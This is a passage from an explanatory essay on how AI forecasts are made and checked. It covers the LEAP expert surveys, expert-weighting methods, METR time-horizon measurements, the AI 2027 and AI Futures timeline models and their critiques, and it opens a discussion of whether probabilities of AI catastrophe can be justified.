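The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025, partly to avoid these problems. The institute asks the same people five or six new questions about once a month and plans to repeat some of them each year. The first three waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

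Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the Institute adds prizes for accuracy and for well-written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves, and the Institute publishes extracts and summaries. For example, one expert thought nothing in the three years since ChatGPT justified expecting rapid progress by 2030, while another called the improvement over the same period "qualitatively immense".

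LEAP's response rate looks even lower than AI Impacts'. Of the roughly 4,000 experts on its lists, about 280, or 7 percent, had completed a survey. Most of the others on the panel seem to have joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of invitees and 28 percent of respondents, while employees of top AI labs made up 18 percent of invitees and only 8 percent of respondents. The Institute knew enough about the people it invited to correct for some of the differences between invitees and respondents.

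The correction gives less weight to people from groups that responded at higher rates. Suppose people tied to effective altruism put some risk at 30 percent on average, and everyone else put it at 10 percent. The unweighted average would be 0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 10, or 15.6 percent. Weighted to match the invitees' proportions, it would be 0.14 × 30 + 0.86 × 10, or 12.8 percent. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to their main results. But weighting can't help if the people in each group who answered think differently from those who didn't.

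### How much do the medians hide?

A median can describe a view that few people hold. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Six of these seven famous mathematical problems were unsolved when the experts answered. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

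For most numerical questions, participants also give values they think have a 25 percent and a 75 percent chance of being too high. The Institute can use these to split the total variance of the panel's forecasts into the average variance of each person's own forecast and the variance between people's average forecasts. Each accounts for about half. The median combines forecasts from people who disagree about how AI works and how quickly it will spread, so a decision-maker has less reason to treat it as a fair summary than if the experts were individually unsure but agreed with one another.

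The experts' professions don't explain the disagreement. In its launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the four types of expert in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters and experts also mostly agreed, unlike in the XPT. One exception was self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, which superforecasters put at 8 percent and experts at 20 percent.

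The panel has already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Its median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75 percent by the end of 2030, and only 23 percent of experts expected it to reach 90 percent by then. According to Todd, it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The median expert also gave AI only a 20 percent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and Todd dates AI's first solution to a major open problem of that kind to the same month.

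### What changed by spring 2026

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first. Participants rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 on Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale". On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the results from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The ratings are averages for people who answered in both waves, and the other rows are medians.

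| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, as rated in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as rated in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year that time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The same people answered both times, so a change in who responded can't explain the rise. About 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier rating, while 15 percent went up by more than one point and 11 percent went down by more than one point.

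The time-horizon forecast was for the end of the year, and the best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's year-end forecast and closed most of the gap between the earlier measurement and the experts' forecast.

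In the same wave, the Institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that beats a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed before 2100 arrived. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year this happens was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

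Headlines about these dates can easily drop the "if so". If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, the overall chance that it comes by 2050 is only 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. The median expert put the conditional chance at 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 62.5 percent in about 2057.

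In the next wave, in May and June, experts answered questions about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts for two scenarios, one in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. The overall figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

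| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | |

To use the conditional figures, a decision-maker needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The overall figures are about what we would get from a one-in-four chance of rapid progress and a three-in-four chance of slow progress, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 is 2 percent. This is a rough guess, because it leaves out the Institute's "moderate" scenario and a weighted average of medians isn't generally the overall median. LEAP's first wave seemed to show directly how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

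### The 23 percent that was not a probability

In November 2025, the Institute reported in its first results that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every freelance software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

But the survey question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress so far, not how probable each outcome was. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed the difference by reading the question in the report's appendix. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, in which expecting Joe Biden to win 55 percent of the vote is different from giving him a 55 percent chance of winning.

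The pseudonymous writer titotal worked out how much the wording could matter. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent.

The share of panelists is different again. Suppose there are 57 panelists, and the expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scores this kind of answer by its squared error, so the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13. That is about 21 panelists, or 37 percent (titotal gives 20, or 35 percent). The same expert could therefore give three honest answers:

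| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% |

The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and participants probably read it in different ways. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted misreading it as a question about which scenario would get the most votes. A footnote in the report described it similarly. Nobody can tell how many of the answers behind the 23 percent were probabilities and how many were shares of the vote, so the Institute could not report the figure even as a forecast of the vote.

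By 2 December, three weeks after publication, the Institute had corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question itself. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the Institute needs something it can count to score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that asking them to predict the panel's view gets a more useful answer than asking for their own. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each had other evidence supporting them.

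These are good reasons to include a question that can be scored, but titotal objected that a single question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects the panel to be evenly split might think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might think the panelists will choose at random. titotal suggested first asking for the probability of each scenario and then asking how the panel would vote, which would have taken participants a few more minutes. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids part of the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

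Bouchard also argued that the choice of scenarios may have pushed the answers upwards. Even the "slow" scenario has household robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Neither side can show how large the effect was without a second version of the question.

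### What published questions let outsiders check

Bouchard and titotal could find the error because the Institute had published the full text of its questions. If it had released only the headline figures, the 23 percent would still look like a probability. The appendix also shows smaller problems, such as an outdated baseline in the question about how many work hours would involve generative AI. Participants were told that the current share was 2 percent, but a later version of the source put it at about 4.1 percent. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, which is nine times the figure they saw but only about 4.4 times the revised one. Participants who made their forecasts by multiplying the current share may therefore have forecast too low.

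The exact wording of a survey question also determines which events count. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, but a reader who saw only the headline might have thought the forecast had come true.

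Outsiders have also checked the Institute's summaries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that a blog post about the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that argument, but readers can compare the two documents.

### Giving the better experts more weight

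LEAP's weights make the panel resemble the people it invited. They do nothing to favour experts who forecast well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for doing that, which he called the classical model and described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have used it to estimate the risks of volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents, among other things. It works like this:

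1. The analyst writes perhaps ten test questions in the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every test question and every question of real interest, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The answer should have a 5 percent chance of falling below the low value, a 50 percent chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance of falling below the high one.
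3. The analyst uses the test questions to give each expert a calibration score and an information score, and multiplies the two to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.
4. The analyst combines the experts' forecasts on the real questions using these weights.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. If *p* is the expected share in each bin and *s* is the actual share, the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins measures the gap between them. Multiplied by twice the number of test questions, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance.

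The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is the sum over the bins of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that each bin covers. Suppose two experts, Carla and Dan, answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and each repeats their own three values for every question.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values | 25, 50, 75 | 40, 50, 60 |
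| True answers in each bin | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

Dan's forecasts are three times as informative as Carla's, but six of the ten answers fell outside his ranges, when only one should have. Experts' calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while their information scores seldom differ by more than a few times. The weights therefore depend mostly on calibration, and an expert gains little by giving narrower ranges.

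Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights with some of the test questions and check the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 80 percent of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by calibration multiplied by information. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do this well only about once in a thousand tries.

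Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Someone preparing for a disaster may be better off with a wide range that contains the answer than with a narrow one that is a little less reliable, so even this favourable result doesn't settle which weights to use.

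An earlier check was less favourable. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Defenders of the method replied that this check is biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question.

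Ten questions is also a small sample. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score from 0 to 1, because the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do worse by chance. If two such experts answer separate sets of questions, one will score at least twice as high as the other about half the time, and at least nine times as high about one time in nine. Some of the difference in experts' weights will therefore be noise.

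For AI, the hardest part is finding suitable test questions. A volcanologist can be tested on details of past eruptions that few people remember, but AI researchers already know the important benchmark results and could look up the others. Questions about new results avoid this problem, and LEAP collects the ranges this test would need. But most benchmarks follow the same trend, so ten such questions might amount to only one or two independent tests.

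Test questions from other subjects are easier to find but may be of little help in judging AI forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had earlier scores for 832 of LEAP's public participants on 24 short-range questions, on topics such as the average US temperature and Meta's share price. They compared the more accurate half of these participants with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on half of the forecasts. On the others, the more accurate group expected less progress slightly more often than it expected more. Weighting these people by their records would therefore have changed the AI forecasts very little.

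## What does publishing a model of AI timelines make it possible to check?

A forecaster who publishes a model shows how they reached their answer, which a survey respondent who answers "2047" seldom does. Three such models have shaped the debate about AI timelines: Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" of 2020, the model behind "AI 2027", and the AI Futures Model that replaced it. Nobody can score their main forecasts yet, because the events have not happened, but people have found serious mistakes in all three models.

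### From brains to a date

Cotra wrote "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Use that figure and other biological facts to estimate how much computation it would take to train the system with the methods of 2020.
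3. Lower this requirement every year, because better algorithms do more with the same computation.
4. Estimate how much computation the biggest spender could buy each year, given falling hardware prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which the amount someone could buy overtakes the requirement.

The second step was the most uncertain, so Cotra used six anchors. The lowest was the computation one brain does while a person grows up, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave the lowest anchor a weight of 5 percent, the highest 10 percent and the four in between a combined 75 percent, and left 10 percent for the chance that none of them was enough. The result was a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

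The clearest mistake was in the third step. Cotra assumed that the required computation would halve every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement to a quarter, while halving every eight months cuts it to about 1/180. The only study of the subject in 2020 had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, and Cotra chose a slower rate.

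Readers could identify this mistake decades before 2052 because the assumption had its own line in the model. But they can't tell whether a better estimate would have changed the published date. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 after making about five changes, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Changing other parts of the model could therefore give an earlier date without correcting the mistake. Some readers suspect that if the algorithmic estimate had been higher, social pressure would have led Cotra to adjust something else to keep the date respectable. The lack of other studies in 2020 is a reason to doubt this, but nobody can test it with the spreadsheet.

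Cotra has since moved to METR, and her view has changed a great deal. In November 2026, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating the latest evidence implies superintelligence within a year (Cotra, 2026).

### How METR measures a time horizon

The two later models rely less on biology and more on measurements of what AI systems can do, especially METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

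P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, meaning the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and *β* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A curve through those two points has a *β* of about 0.8. It implies that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26 percent of eight-hour tasks and that its 99 percent horizon would be half a minute. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

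The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long an AI system can work alone. The system usually finishes much sooner. METR's professionals start without any background on the task, like new hires, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that software can score.

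METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can test these figures. METR averages the times of people's successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and for failed attempts. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times could also make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

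In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a different problem in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some past doublings may have been easier than the next ones will be.

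The best systems are also becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has too few long tasks to be more exact, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

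### From three hours to a month

Anyone can extrapolate a time horizon from METR's May 2026 result, which was 3.1 hours at 80 percent success. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it would take log₂(167/3.1), or about 5.75, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI will reach the month-long horizon after 23 months, in April 2028. If each takes seven months, AI will reach it after 40 months, in September 2029.

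The table repeats the calculation for longer horizons. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Horizon at 80% success | Doublings needed | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | 23 | 40 | 18 |
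| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 | 65 | 25 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 | 76 | 27 |

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time, the horizon required and the shape of the curve, and less on the starting point. If METR's 3.1 hours were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. If the curve speeds up, the required horizon also matters much less, because the later doublings take so little time.

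Recent data don't settle the doubling time. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the best published 80 percent horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes to 3.1 hours, or one doubling every 3.1 months. But that estimate uses only two models, and METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would reach 80 percent success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. In the four-month column, that milestone now falls only a few months after that date.

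The calculation leaves out anything that could change the trend, such as a fall in investment or AI speeding up its own development. It also assumes real work is like METR's tasks. Naam compared extrapolated 80 percent horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If that gap stayed the same, AI would need about five more doublings to do a month of real work, which would add 20 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

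AI's time horizon is longer on easier tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50 percent horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. A date for "month-long tasks" therefore means little unless the forecaster also states which tasks and how reliably AI must do them.

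### The model behind "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published their scenario, *AI 2027*, with supporting forecasts. One forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. It used two methods. The first extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The second estimated when AI would do as well as possible on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real programming. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

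That June, titotal worked through the model's equations and code and published a long critique. Much of it concerned a curve like the one in the last column of the table, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.9²*T* + …, which adds up to 10*T* months. With a *T* of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

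As titotal pointed out, this rule makes the starting horizon almost irrelevant to the date. AI with a horizon of 15 minutes would reach a working year in about 34 months. AI with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second would need 36 more doublings, but they would add only 11 months. The model gives nearly the same date for a useful assistant as for a system that can do nothing, so the date comes mostly from the assumed curve.

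The argument for such a curve is that if AI eventually does every task better than people, however long the task, its horizon on this measure will be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the trend must speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the trend has already started to. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It also warns against fitting a curve that levels off, because tiny differences in the early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. Past data can count against some curves, but several that predict very different futures may fit about equally well.

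titotal also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not show the curve in their model. Readers had been using the published graphs to check progress. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post compared GPT-5's 25 minutes with a graph on which the "AI 2027" curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and took the difference as strong evidence against the model. Against the corrected version of the scenario's graph, though, progress was on schedule.

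titotal also ran the model's formula backwards and found that it implied a bigger recent change in how much AI was speeding up research than the model's own authors believed in. Lifland agreed with some of titotal's criticisms and said he would make several changes to the write-up, but he disagreed about method. titotal was happy for people to build rough models as an exercise, but not to base major life decisions on them. Lifland replied that people have to plan around some guess about AI, and that ignoring the possibility of early dates is also a guess.

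Even the people who produced the forecast disagreed about its inputs. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored it, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a replacement model at the end of 2025. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

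The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because its authors expected a smaller speed-up from AI that had automated only part of the work. titotal had criticised how the old model handled this speed-up, which means the authors revised a contested part of the model before anyone could test the forecast. They then twice moved their median dates for an automated coder earlier.

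| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster; Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates based on coding speed and revenue |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's April changes mattered. He cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. In a plain extrapolation from 1.5 hours, the best 80 percent horizon at the time, the first change brings the forecast forward by about 18 months and the second by another six. The full model's forecast moved by only about 18 months in total, because the model assumes that doublings get faster. Kokotajlo based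 the first change largely on new measurements. He made the second because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a reason that readers can't check in the same way.

By August, the authors thought that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, and preferred the second. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

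Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder required an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Lifland and colleagues describe mixed evidence for these numbers. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 4, which was probably too high. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029. Starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that Lifland and colleagues derived from the employee surveys, moves it to about May 2027.

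Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, so the forecasts were not independent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen output from the simple uplift model before he chose his.

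The model also shows some of what its authors disagree about. The AI Futures Project lists the inputs that separate Kokotajlo's dates from Lifland's, and says the biggest difference outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. They can argue about the specific inputs, but no measurement will settle the rest of their disagreement before an automated coder arrives.

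### The November update

The newest update appeared on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

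Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. You get the same figure if progress was 1.9 times as fast in total and AI accounted for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which by the same calculation would put AI's effect at 1.2 or 2.6.

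An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was so far outside the model's predictions that the forecasters treated the model as wrong. The correction they had made after "AI 2027" may have gone in the wrong direction, because the new figure put AI's contribution ahead of the original scenario. A critic can be right that a formula is unsound even if the number that replaces it is further from the truth.

The authors' new forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues list the dates from several methods:

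| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |

The February date depends on the few simulations that produced a speed-up that large. Keeping only those runs is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain, but if the equations are wrong, those runs may have matched the evidence for the wrong reasons. The authors considered several explanations for the failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

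Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence that changed the forecast. They can enter 1.7 into the AI Futures Model, but only METR and Anthropic can see most of the reasons for believing that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence could support several interpretations.

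An earlier explainer by Tadepalli, which largely supported METR's findings, showed that AI could account for the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the idea that AI explains the acceleration by working out what else a sevenfold speed-up would imply. Under its assumptions, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to giving up its best AI models.

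The 98 percent figure fits a rule in which a team with *N* times as many people works only √*N* times as fast. Keeping 2 percent of the staff divides their number by 50, which cuts their speed by a factor of √50, or about 7. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their headcount to keep the newest models instead of much older ones. By the same rule, AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent. The two companies may differ, and Tadepalli expects the real effect to be higher. But his check shows that people can give very different answers about the same speed-up depending on how they are asked.

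Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Doubling it relative to the previous trend would make progress about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, which the November forecast gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of happening before 2028. That step may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research. METR's report has no evidence on the step, so someone who already expected progress to stall there has no reason to change their mind.

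### How exact are the dates?

Readers of these models need to know whether a date is the most likely year or the median. "AI 2027" was named for the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, though many people took the title as their prediction. Their median dates were later, because they gave some probability to many years after 2027 and almost none to the years before it. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and every later year less than that, 2027 is the most likely year even though the other years have a combined chance of 80 percent.

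Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (January 2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct news articles about how far their forecasts had moved. Part of the confusion came from their website, which used Lifland's inputs by default. Those inputs give later dates than Kokotajlo's, so they changed the default to Kokotajlo's. A visitor who kept the default settings would then have seen an earlier forecast from the same model, though neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo had learned anything new about AI.

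Until August, the authors had also not agreed on what they were forecasting. Some assumed that governments might slow AI down, while others assumed that development would go as fast as technology allowed. They then all adopted the second assumption, so their dates are conditional, as IHME's projections of COVID-19 deaths were.

Lifland's August median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead, the third author, got a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered it to 60 percent by judgment.

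## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be justified without a record or a tested theory?

Critics found mistakes in the AI timeline models by checking individual assumptions against data. They can seldom do this with estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because most of those estimates come without a model. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) mentions one from September 2026 by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His personal estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was more than 10 percent.

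In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use such probabilities to justify policy. They don't object to people forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies and individuals using the results.

### No comparable cases and no tested theory

A forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or pointing to a record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

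Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past cases. The estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they compare, but that is accurate enough to set a price. For AI, people have suggested three reference classes: the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

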